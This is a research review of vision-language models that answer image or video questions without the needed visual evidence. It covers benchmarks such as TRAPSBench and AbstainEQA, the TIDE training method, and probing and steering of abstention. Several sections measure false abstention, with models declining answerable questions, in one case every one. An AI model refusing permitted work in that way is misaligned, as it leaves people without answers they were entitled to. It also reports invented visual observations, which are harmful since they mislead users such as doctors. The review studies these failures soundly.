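Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top.

These ratios are not adjusted for lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 52%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing without the images. Some medical questions come with written case descriptions, which can legitimately supply part of the answer.

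Asadi and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration using a model that cannot process images. They trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did so by learning which answers go with which wordings, not by learning to read X-rays.

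When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. On one test, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. They suggest that a model uses more of the hidden patterns in a test when it behaves as though an image were present. The prompt with the warning also differed in other ways, such as by asking for a reason, so the comparison does not establish that the model has two separate ways of working. It does show that testers who ask models to guess can underestimate how much of a test the models can answer without pictures.

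Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three tests. On one microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck along with those that can be answered from the text alone. Three models choosing at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions.

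Ahmed and colleagues repeated the exercise with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026. Lucky guesses are much less likely on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions, and at least one of the five models answered 17.5% of the open-ended ones correctly without the image. On average, the models explicitly declined 49% of questions about text in everyday scenes and 43% of those about documents, but almost none of those about microscope images. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply 79% of the time, and Ahmed and colleagues did not count empty replies as declining, which lowers these averages. All five models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

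### Why ignoring the image costs so little

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to how vision-language models learn. In training, a model receives an image V and a question Q and assigns a probability to the reference answer A. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so confident wrong answers are penalized most. The lowest average loss any model can reach is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the question and image are known.

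Now take a model that ignores every image. The best it can do is learn how often each answer follows each question, for an average loss of H(A|Q). The price of ignoring the image is the difference, which is the conditional mutual information between image and answer:

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

For a yes/no question that the image always settles, H(A|Q,V) is zero and the price is simply H(A|Q). If half of the answers are "yes", that is one bit. If 90% are "yes", it is

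−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

At 99%, it falls to about 0.08 bits. If the question is whether an X-ray is free of fractures, a model that always favors "yes" would come very close to the best possible loss while missing every fracture.

The premise fits some kinds of question much better than others. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, adding the images raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM but by 77.3 points on questions about scanned documents. Accuracy gains do not measure mutual information directly, but a model that ignored documents would clearly get many more of those questions wrong. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that randomly deleting three quarters of the pieces a model divides an image into lowered accuracy by only about 3% on a test of whether objects are present. That is weaker evidence, because the remaining quarter may still show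 most objects.

The result proves that the loss barely penalizes ignoring the image when the answers are predictable, but not that training produces a model that ignores it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language part of the model, already trained on vast amounts of text, predicts so many answers correctly early in training that little error remains to train the vision part. A model that reads images well may also describe images that were never supplied, and the small penalty for ignoring images does not explain that.

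### Replies that training never corrects

The second part of the account is that every training example normally pairs a question with the image it is about. The loss is an average over these examples, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to a blank image. Two models could name the color of every kettle in the training photographs equally well and have the same loss, even if one would report that a blank image is blank and the other would describe a red kettle.

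Further training on ordinary examples can raise a model's mirage rate. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with their correct images and short correct answers. Its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4% on blank and wrong images, and from 72.4% to 100% on blank images alone.

To explain what a mirage contains, Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model *imputes* the missing image, filling it in from the question. In a simplified form, it averages its answers over the images v that usually accompany such a question:

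p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) · p(v | q)

If 60% of the photographs that accompany questions about moles show a melanoma, a model that always recognizes melanoma will diagnose it 60% of the time when there is no photograph. This would explain the skew towards disease, because people tend to photograph moles that worry them and textbooks print the abnormal ones.

But the imputation is an assumption that replies alone cannot confirm. The sum on the right equals p(a | q) when the imputed images follow the same distribution as the training images. A model that forms something like an internal picture would then give each answer as often as a model that only continues familiar wording.

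In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether mirage-like replies could be distinguished from others by the hidden states of two open models. They counted a reply to a question with an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. They reworded questions slightly until a model gave a mirage-like reply to one version and not to another. Probes that compared the two hidden states identified the mirage-like reply in 96% to 97% of pairs from a radiology test, but in only 71% to 76% of pairs from MedXpertQA-MM. Ben-Levi and colleagues think that models construct false visual content for the radiology questions and rely more on habits of wording for the MedXpertQA-MM questions.

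They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Some of their probes used hidden states from the reply, so the signal may partly reflect what the model had already written, although a simple classifier given only the words did worse. They also did not test whether altering the hidden states would stop the mirages.

Filling in a missing image can sometimes help a model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) uses a component that predicts internal image features from the text. On school science questions whose images the experimenters had removed, this made the model less overconfident without lowering accuracy. The predicted features can help a model use what the text already implies, but they cannot supply details found only in the image, such as the number on a particular license plate.

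### Training on blank and wrong images

If mirages come from missing training examples, the obvious remedy is to supply them. Ahmed and colleagues do this with a two-stage method called TIDE.

The first stage changes only the projector, which converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Each question comes with five candidate images: its own, one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), one from a different domain, and two that belong to other questions. Training, which uses no answers in this stage, moves the question's internal representation closer to that of its own image and away from those of the other four.

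The second stage freezes the projector and trains a small set of added weights in the language model on 3,000 questions, each with four kinds of image, weighted equally. The table shows what the model learns to reply for each kind and how Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds.

| Image shown with the question | Reply in training | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
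|---|---|---|---|
| The correct image | The answer | 2.6% false abstention | 14.8% false abstention |
| A black image | The image is blank | 73.9% mirages | 0.4% mirages |
| A wrong image from another domain | The image does not show what the question asks about | 23.7% mirages | 3.5% mirages |
| A wrong image from the same domain | The same reply | 37.5% mirages | 24.4% mirages |

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten open models, three of them with more than one seed, for 15 trained versions. On 1,000 held-out questions, the mirage rate across the three kinds of unsuitable image fell in every version, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same domain. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family produced fewer mirages to begin with, but the 72-billion-parameter model still had a rate of 28.1% before training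 and 10.1% after.

The improvement carried over to images and subjects outside the training set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, a separate test whose wrong images were chosen differently, and its accuracy hardly changed. Removing a domain from the second stage's training data made little difference to mirages in that domain.

GPT-5.5 judged the replies, using short captions of the images the models received. People who checked a sample counted fewer mirages than GPT-5.5 did, both for the original Qwen model (39.4% against 44.8%) and after TIDE (11.8% against 13.9%). The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower, but the improvement is real. Ahmed and colleagues also tried the judging prompt from the Stanford study, which uses only the reply. That prompt gave a rate of 74.1% for the original model, mostly because it miscounted replies to wrong images.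 Its results for blank images closely matched people's judgments, so the miscounting is not a reason to doubt the Phantom-0 results.

The drawback is that models decline questions they could have answered. Across the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% and was highest in the seeds with the fewest mirages. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate overall, 2.9%, but when given the correct image, it wrongly declined 44.3% of questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

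Much of this variation reflects how readily each version declines rather than how well it recognizes an unsuitable image. Ahmed and colleagues made one Qwen version less likely to begin a refusal without retraining it. On a smaller set of questions, its false abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its mirage rate rose only to 10.3%. Two seeds that had looked very different had nearly the same mirage rate when compared at equal levels of false abstention. Anyone who uses the method would need to set how readily the model declines, since this otherwise depends on the random seed.

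### Where the theorem and the experiments part

Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about how to rule out models that ignore images. It concerns a contrast based on how much each candidate image raises the probability of the correct answer:

S(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank)

The loss is low when the correct image scores much higher than the other four candidates. A model that ignores images gives all five the same score, so its loss is log 5, no better than picking one at random. According to the theorem, if images carry any information about the answers, a model that ignores them cannot minimize the sum of this loss and the usual one.

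In a preliminary study with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on this contrast lowered the mirage rate only from 75.9% to 71.8%, measured with the judge that considers only the reply. The training itself had worked, since the share of sampled training questions for which the correct image scored highest rose from 75.0% to 93.8%.

This is because the blank term in the formula is the same for all five candidates, so it cancels when the loss compares their scores. The model learns which image best supports an answer, but not what to say when there is no image. The theorem rules out a model that always ignores its images, but most mirages may come from models that use images when they have them.

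The first stage of TIDE uses a different contrast, between questions and images, which the theorem does not cover. On its own, this stage raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. In the preliminary study, the second stage alone did about as well as both together, with mirage rates of 9.7% and 9.4%. On MMStar, using both gave a lower rate, 5.2% against 7.3%. Still, nearly all of the benefit comes from the blank and wrong images in the second stage. This supports the explanation based on missing training examples much more than the one based on the weak penalty for ignoring images.

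### The limits of vision or a check for mismatched images

A model trained this way might have learned to recognize when a question asks for something its image cannot show, or only to check whether the image and question belong together. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on different sets of examples, and the results help distinguish these two possibilities.

| Training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate | False abstention |
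|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| The same, with wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| Correct images, with some questions that no still image can answer | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| An existing dataset that includes false premises about valid images | 73.9% | 1.4% |

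In the second-to-last row, the model learned to decline questions that an image cannot answer, such as who took it, what lay outside the frame or what happened afterwards. It still answered questions about blank and wrong images, because it had learned to refuse based on the wording of the questions. In seven of the ten domains, where the questions did not resemble the refused ones, it attempted at least 95% of the questions with unsuitable images. Training on false premises did not carry over to unsuitable images either.

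Results from simple detectors also support the narrower reading. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a separate network, trained to match pictures with text, to decide whether to release a model's answer. Mirages had made up 57.3% to 75.0% of results across 14 models, and the detector alone cut this to 7.5%. Ahmed and colleagues placed a similar detector in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and got a mirage rate of 6.0%, the same as with TIDE, with a slightly lower rate of false abstention. Such a detector measures only how well a picture matches a text. With TIDE, however, the model answered more questions correctly when the image was right, an improvement a detector cannot make because it can only discard answers.

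Some evidence suggests that TIDE teaches more than this. The full TIDE model had never trained on blurred images, yet its false abstention rate rose from 29.2% to 63.0% as Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images. Abstaining more often is reasonable when detail disappears. But a heavily blurred photograph also starts to resemble a blank one, so the model may have been responding to the lack of visible content.

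Medical models without such training vary widely in how often they abstain as images degrade. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that MedGemma, an open medical model, had interpreted correctly, added noise or blur in steps, and ended with a completely black image. They looked for the first step at which MedGemma's rate of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent answer. Even with an option to abstain, MedGemma answered between 16% and 100% of the questions at that step, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Probes on its hidden states predicted whether it would answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.994, but they did not predict whether the damaged image still contained the answer.

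TIDE's four kinds of image do not include the most common problem in ordinary photography, where the picture is the right one but the necessary detail is too small, hidden or out of frame. He and Chen trained Rep2Act on gaps of that kind. If someone asks about the kettle in their kitchen but their photograph cuts off the end of the worktop where it stands, the picture still matches the question, and a check for mismatches would let the question through. TIDE's low mirage rates therefore do not show that it would decline to answer in such a case. Its standard refusal, that the image does not show what the person asked about, would be true of the cropped photograph, but the person would not learn from it that they need to turn the camera.

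Some mismatches also cannot be detected from the image alone. TIDE left the most mirages on chest X-rays, where the wrong image is another X-ray of the same kind. An audit of 3,000 training pairs found only two in which the wrong image plausibly showed what the question asked about. That count may leave out pairs with questions such as "Is there a fracture?", which an X-ray without a fracture also answers. If a hospital system attaches another patient's X-ray, the model can describe it accurately and still mislead the doctor. Only other information, such as a patient identifier, could reveal the mistake.

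## Physics videos with the outcome hidden

People can disagree about whether a careful viewer could find the answer to a question in an ordinary photograph. A simulated video leaves less room for disagreement, because the simulator records what happened and the experimenters choose what to withhold. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used the physics simulator MuJoCo to build 1,404 matched pairs of test items. Each pair has a *control* item with a definite answer and a *void* item with a single change that makes the question unanswerable.

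| Set | Pairs | What the void changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | 202 | An opaque wall blocks the view of what happens |
| Early stop | 500 | The video ends before a chaotic outcome resolves |
| Unobservable detail | 202 | The video is intact, but the question asks for something it cannot show |
| False premise | 500 | The video is intact, but the wording of the question gives away that it is faulty |

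These sets call for different replies. Another camera angle would reveal what the wall hides, and a longer recording would show how an interrupted scene ends. More footage would not supply an unobservable detail, and a false premise needs correcting.

The early-stop scenes include seesaws, tumbling dice and balls falling through rows of pins. Tiny differences at the start lead to different results in these scenes, so a viewer cannot work out the ending from the earlier frames. Stopping a video early would not hide the outcome if the rest of the motion were predictable.

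### One pair from start to finish

In one scene, a ball falls onto a seesaw with a red bin on its left and a blue bin on its right. The question is whether the ball ended up in the left bin, in the right bin or somewhere else. The control video includes the outcome, and the correct answer comes from the simulator's record. The void video stops before the outcome, so the correct answer is that the video does not show where the ball ended up.

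The standard prompt describes the model as a reasoning module in a robot and requests a brief analysis and a final answer. It does not mention abstaining. The guided prompt adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. Three language models then read each reply, without seeing the video, and decide by majority vote whether the model abstained. A reply that expresses doubt but still picks an outcome counts as an answer.

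Qwen3-VL Instruct, a large open model, was given a void video with the standard prompt and answered that the ball had landed slightly to the right and would tip the plank toward the right bin. When asked "What is the weight of the red color?", the same model answered that color has no weight, which counts as abstaining, unlike its answer about the ball.

The first reply has some basis, since a ball that lands right of center may be somewhat more likely to end up on the right. "Probably the right bin, but the video stops too soon to tell" could be more useful than "I don't know", but it earns no credit on TRAPSBench. Some of the judgments are also debatable. Pramono and colleagues cite a reply that the ball would enter neither bin as an example of correct hesitation, although "somewhere else" was one of the possible answers.

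### A score that refusing everything cannot raise

To avoid rewarding models that always refuse, Pramono and colleagues start from the difference between abstention recall and false abstention. A model that abstains equally often on voids and controls gets zero, however often that is. This difference does not show whether the model's answers are right, so they multiply it by accuracy on the controls:

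PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

The Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS) is a model's accuracy on the controls multiplied by its abstention rate on the voids minus its abstention rate on the controls, or accuracy × (void abstention − control abstention). A model that always abstains scores 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. A model that never abstains scores 1 × (0 − 0) = 0 even if it answers every control correctly. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.9% of the hidden-outcome controls correctly. It abstained on 44.1% of the voids and 2.6% of the controls, so its score was 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026) ≈ 0.31.

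The table shows six of the sixteen models tested. All figures are averages over the four sets.

| Model | Abstention recall, standard prompt | Abstention recall, guided prompt | PECS, standard | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning budget | 30% | 86% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
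| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 0.160 | 0.215 |

The best score was 0.292 without the hint and 0.568 with it. Multiplying a model's average accuracy by its average abstention rate gives slightly different figures, about 0.30 and 0.58, because the score is calculated by multiplying the rates before averaging.

For most models, the hint hardly changed accuracy and caused few false abstentions. But for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, the false abstention rate rose from 2.8% to 25.6%, which canceled most of the model's gain in recall.

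A low score can also reflect poor vision. In an earlier version of the test, the models correctly named the color on top of a tumbling die only 25.5% of the time with the full video. Guessing among the six colors would be right 16.7% of the time. A model that cannot make out the die lacks the evidence in both videos, but it loses points for saying so about the control.

All sixteen models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on real recordings of everyday activities. When asked for a brief answer based on the video, the two models declined to answer 47.9% and 39.4% of the unanswerable questions, respectively. When the prompt offered a choice of answering, guessing or refusing, these figures rose to 78.0% and 86.2%, and the models refused at most 0.5% of the answerable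 questions. The tests differ too much from TRAPSBench for a direct comparison, but a hint still made a large difference for these newer models.

Zhang and colleagues also labeled some questions "guessable", meaning that visible clues narrow the answer without settling it. None of their ten models gave a correct, suitably hedged guess on more than 3.3% of these questions when they weren't offered the option to guess. GPT-6.1 Terra did so on 49.8% when it was offered that option.

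### Faulty questions and missing evidence

In TRAPSBench, the models were better at noticing a faulty question than a gap in a video. Pramono and colleagues report that the median model abstained about four times as often on faulty questions as on videos with gaps. GPT-5 with medium reasoning abstained 197 times as often on false-premise questions as on early-stop videos.

Both ratios come from the original version of the test. A later review found some reused videos and some questions that did not match what happened on screen. Pramono and colleagues discarded 24 of the 226 hidden-outcome pairs, corrected 22 others, clarified the questions about early-stop videos and ran the models again. They did not update the false-premise questions, so the published comparison uses the older results on both sides.

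The ratio was 197 because GPT-5 abstained on about 0.1% of early-stop videos, compared with 14.6% of false-premise questions. In the corrected test, it abstained on 6.1% of early-stop videos, which would lower the ratio to about 2.4. This comparison is rough because the new runs came months later, and the companies may have changed their models by then.

The corrected results allow a fair comparison between hidden outcomes and unobservable details, and the gap in abstention remains. Fourteen of the sixteen models abstained more often on the unobservable details, and the median ratio was about 3.3. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained slightly more often on the hidden outcomes.

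A model can reject "What is the weight of the red color?" without watching the video, so abstaining on that question is no evidence that it checks what the video shows. To decline the original question about the seesaw, the model has to notice that the ball never comes to rest on screen.

The models also abstained more often when the gap was easier to notice. In the original hidden-outcome set, they abstained on 27.0% of voids in the three types of scene where an obvious barrier interrupts the action, such as a tunnel that two balls race through. In the other twelve types, they abstained on 4.9%. They never abstained when asked whether a block would slide off a surface or whether a ball on a spring would clear a barrier.

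### Reasoning helped some models and hurt others

Pramono and colleagues compared the same models with more and less reasoning before the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44.1% of the hidden-outcome voids with reasoning on and 14.4% with it off. On early-stop videos, the rates were closer, at 42.7% with reasoning and 39.1% without.

Among the large Qwen3-VL models, by contrast, the version trained to reason abstained less often than the ordinary version on all four sets. On early-stop videos, it abstained 1.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the ordinary version. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given no hint, reducing its reasoning budget hardly changed its overall score. GPT-5's abstention recall was 12% with reasoning off, 9% at medium effort and 10% at high effort, while GPT-5 Pro's was 18%.

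To see what went wrong, Pramono and colleagues sampled, for each of six models, about 100 voids that the model had answered anyway. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of these answers included an invented observation. Qwen's reasoning contained expressions of doubt in 24% of its sampled cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did in 20%. In a separate example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the six, produced an answer in which a hidden object entered the frame after one second, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

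Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini acts on its doubts more often than Qwen does. The abstention rates are consistent with this, but the doubt figures alone cannot show it, because they cover only cases where the model answered and so exclude every case where doubt led it to abstain.

They suggest that some training rewards fluent, committed answers without penalizing speculation, but they did not test this. The effect also varies within the Qwen3-VL family. On Zhang and colleagues' real videos, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version declined 26.5% of unanswerable questions when asked for a brief answer, compared with 10.6% for the ordinary version. When the prompt offered a choice between guessing and refusing, the reasoning version declined 75.8% and the ordinary version 86.8%.

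### Can a probe recognize a different kind of gap?

A model that answers a void may still represent internally that something is missing, as He and Chen found with photographs. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of three open models to distinguish voids from controls. Probes trained and tested on the same set reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer onward. This is weak evidence that the models represent the missing outcome, because the probes could have relied on the visible difference between videos with and without a wall.

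They therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another.

| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome → early stop | 0.757 | 0.868 | 0.695 |
| Early stop → hidden outcome | 0.882 | 0.715 | 0.640 |
| Hidden outcome → unobservable detail | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Hidden outcome → false premise | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.962 |
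| Early stop → unobservable detail | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.522 |
| False premise → unobservable detail | 0.573 | 0.896 | 0.830 |

The results in the first four rows count against the simplest rival explanation, that the probes detect only the visual change they trained on. A probe that only recognized walls would fail on the early-stop videos, which contain no added wall, and on the faulty questions, where the control and void use the same video.

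The probes also did more than predict that the model was about to abstain. When Pramono and colleagues repeated the tests using only voids that the model had answered under the standard prompt, the average AUROC for each type of transfer fell by no more than about 0.03 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The figures are probably still too high, because the table reports the best layer for each row and model, chosen using the test set's labels. Qwen3-VL-8B has 37 layers to choose from. This matters most for the faulty questions, which are worded differently from the controls. Differently worded questions tend to occupy different regions of a model's hidden states, so even an unrelated direction may separate them well at some layer. Fixing the layer before the test would give a fairer estimate. In text models, where wording is a known problem, Wagner found an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.76 between two sets of questions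 with little vocabulary in common.

The transfer between hidden outcomes and early stops has another possible explanation. In both kinds of void, the final event is missing from the frames, while the controls show it. A probe could therefore learn to detect whether an ending is visible rather than whether the evidence is sufficient. TRAPSBench videos without a visible ending usually lack sufficient evidence too, but the evidence is sufficient when the viewer can predict the ending from the earlier frames.

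To tell whether a probe detects insufficient evidence or only cuts and walls, a test would need videos that stop early but still have a predictable outcome, and videos with a wall that hides nothing relevant. A probe that detects insufficient evidence should classify both kinds as answerable, while one that detects cuts or walls would not. TRAPSBench has no such controls.

Another result suggests that visible cues do matter. Pramono and colleagues used a simpler classifier that assigns each hidden state to the closer of two group averages. It detected 89% of voids with an object behind a wall, but only 34% of those with an object leaving a tunnel and 7% of the interrupted dice videos. Detection rates should not vary this much if the signal responded only to whether the question had an answer.

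The models' replies to real videos show a similar pattern. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some clips with blank ones, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73.0% of the questions without a hint, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 43.0%. They declined only 40.0% and 27.0%, respectively, of a sample of questions whose ordinary videos showed the scene but not the answer. Detecting an obvious fault in the input is easier than judging whether a normal-looking recording contains enough information.

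### Pushing a model toward abstention

To see whether the difference that the probes detect affects the reply, Pramono and colleagues used steering. They took the direction v from the average hidden state for controls to the average for voids at one layer, scaled to length one, and added it while the model processed a different set:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model abstain on controls that it could answer, and a negative α should make it answer voids. The experiments used the original version of the test, with 50 pairs for each combination of direction and target.

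In Qwen3-VL-8B with the guided prompt, directions from the hidden-outcome and unobservable-detail sets raised abstention on controls from 11% to 75%. Directions from the early-stop and false-premise sets raised it only to 15%. Pramono and colleagues infer that a wall makes the lack of evidence obvious and produces a more general signal than an early stop.

These averages combine different targets, and the individual results are less consistent. The table gives the share of controls on which the model abstained at α = 10. The same video and question served as the control for both a hidden outcome and an unobservable detail, so there are only two kinds of target.

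| Source of the direction | Controls from early-stop scenes | Controls from hidden-outcome scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18% | 0% |
| Hidden outcome | 90% | 46% |
| Unobservable detail | 100% | 48% |
| Early stop | 70% | 2% |
| False premise | 96% | 4% |

Every direction, including the false-premise direction, strongly affected the controls from early-stop scenes. Only the first two directions had much effect on the controls from hidden-outcome scenes, so how general a direction appears depends on which controls it is tested on. The 46% and 70% figures come from a simpler keyword search, while the other steered figures come from the judging panel.

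The direction for unobservable details is especially useful for testing the rival explanation because its controls and voids use identical videos, so it cannot contain a representation of a wall. It still made the model abstain on every control from the early-stop scenes, which a purely visual explanation does not account for.

Almost any sufficiently large disturbance may also make the model abstain on these scenes. A comparison with random directions of the same length would test this, but Pramono and colleagues do not report one. The early-stop direction had almost no effect on hidden-outcome controls, so a disturbance of that size does not always cause abstention. But on the scenes where every direction worked, the model already abstained 18% of the time without steering.

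The effect of steering also depended heavily on the prompt. Averaged over eight combinations of direction and target, steering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on controls from 11% to 54% with the guided prompt, but only from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt. Steering in the opposite direction still reduced abstention on voids under the standard prompt, from 10% to 4%. Steering raised LLaVA's abstention on controls to 50% even with the standard prompt. In Qwen, the prompt therefore seems to control whether the signal can lead to a refusal, but this does not hold for every model.

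### One signal or several

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the four directions were not closely aligned, which suggests that they do not all reflect a single signal. The directions for hidden outcomes, unobservable details and false premises had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 with each other, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. These three are therefore related but still about 76 to 79 degrees apart. The early-stop direction was nearly at right angles to all three, with cosines between −0.05 and 0.08.

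The angles do not predict steering effects very well. The false-premise direction belongs to the related group, but on hidden-outcome controls it had almost as little effect as the early-stop direction. The early-stop direction did work well on controls from its own kind of scene.

The pattern of angles also differed between models. In Gemma, the hidden-outcome and early-stop directions were each much closer to the direction for their own faulty questions (cosines of 0.48 and 0.55) than to each other (0.18). Angles can also depend on how researchers scale the hidden states. In *Knowing When Not to Answer: Cross-Domain and Multi-Turn Generalization of Latent Underspecification Signals*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that an apparent separation between kinds of unanswerable text questions disappeared or reversed after a standard rescaling.

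The probing and steering results may concern different directions. Probes use the direction that best separates two groups, while these steering experiments used the difference between the group averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that in text models, the best direction for steering is closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing is.

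A direction from one set that causes abstention in another might reflect a general tendency to decline. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. Steering with one direction also affected abstention for the other two types, while random directions had no effect. A harmful request may not lack any information, so what these directions share cannot be only a signal of missing evidence.

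The causes still seem partly separate, because the features that Hasanov and colleagues used for steering detected mismatches much better than they detected missing correct options. The evidence so far fits a model with several partly distinct signals that can each lead to a refusal. It gives much weaker support to one general measure of whether the input contains the answer.

The steering results record whether the model abstained but not its explanation, so they cannot show whether the hidden-outcome direction is a general signal of missing evidence or carries information about barriers. If steering with that direction produced the explanation that something was blocking the view of an unobstructed seesaw, the direction would carry information about barriers. An explanation that cited only a lack of evidence would strengthen the case for a general signal, although it would be false for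 a video that shows the outcome.

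## Rooms seen by a robot or a single camera

Unlike the viewer of a finished video, a robot that moves around a home can often go and look for missing evidence, but first it has to notice that something is missing. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an elderly person who asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom. If it says the floor is dry, the person may slip.

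Researchers call this task embodied question answering. In one version, a model answers from a recorded walk through a home. In another, it controls the camera and explores until it is ready to answer.

### Questions that people ask about a home

Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and asked each person for ten questions to put to an imagined robot. Two annotators tried to answer all 500 from the videos, and a third person reviewed their disagreements. They concluded that the robot should abstain on 32.4% of the questions. The participants made up their questions on request, so the share could differ for people who live with a robot.

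Wu and colleagues then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, with 1,636 unanswerable questions in five categories and an equal number of answerable ones. The table gives abstention recall for six models from 2024 and 2025, for the best of them, and for people. The examples come from the supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*.

| Category | Example | Useful reply | Range of six models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
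|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable information | "Who repaired the stair railing?" | The images do not show who did it | 2.6–86.3% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Physical interaction needed | "What is in the cabinet beneath the TV?" | I cannot open the cabinet | 1.2–60.9% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| False presupposition | "Is there room on the round dining table to eat?" | The table is rectangular | 0.9–39.7% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
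| Personal preference | "Is the air conditioner optimally situated?" | People disagree about the best position | 0.3–15.1% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Ambiguous reference | "What is painted in the picture?" | Which picture? | 0.0–10.6% | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-5 on 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.0%, compared with 91.2% for people. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted correcting a false premise as abstaining. It missed about 15% of the abstentions that people identified in a sample, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

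Unanswerable questions can also send a robot on a pointless search. When Wu and colleagues reworded answerable questions to make them unanswerable, an exploring agent reached the right place 61.4% of the time, down from 77.2%, and processed 51 frames on average instead of 36. Among 100 successful runs, the path became longer in 44 and shorter in 40. Their breakdown implies that about 13 of these runs involved information unavailable in the house, such as who repaired the railing, and that the path became longer in about ten of them. With ambiguous references, the path more often became shorter. Wu and colleagues think the agent stopped too early because it had no clear target.

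### Prompts, model size and training

Telling a model that it may need to abstain mostly made it abstain more often on all questions, whether or not they were answerable. With a short instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 75.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. Its precision, the share of its abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, dropped from 76.9% to 56.8%. These figures imply that it abstained on about 58% of answerable questions, up from about 9%. An exploring agent given a detailed description of all five categories abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy implies that it also abstained on every answerable one.

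Model size had a weak and uneven effect. Among the Qwen3-VL models, recall rose from 23.6% with 2 billion parameters to 33.9% with 8 billion, then fell to 31.3% with 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter version trained to reason reached 21.7%.

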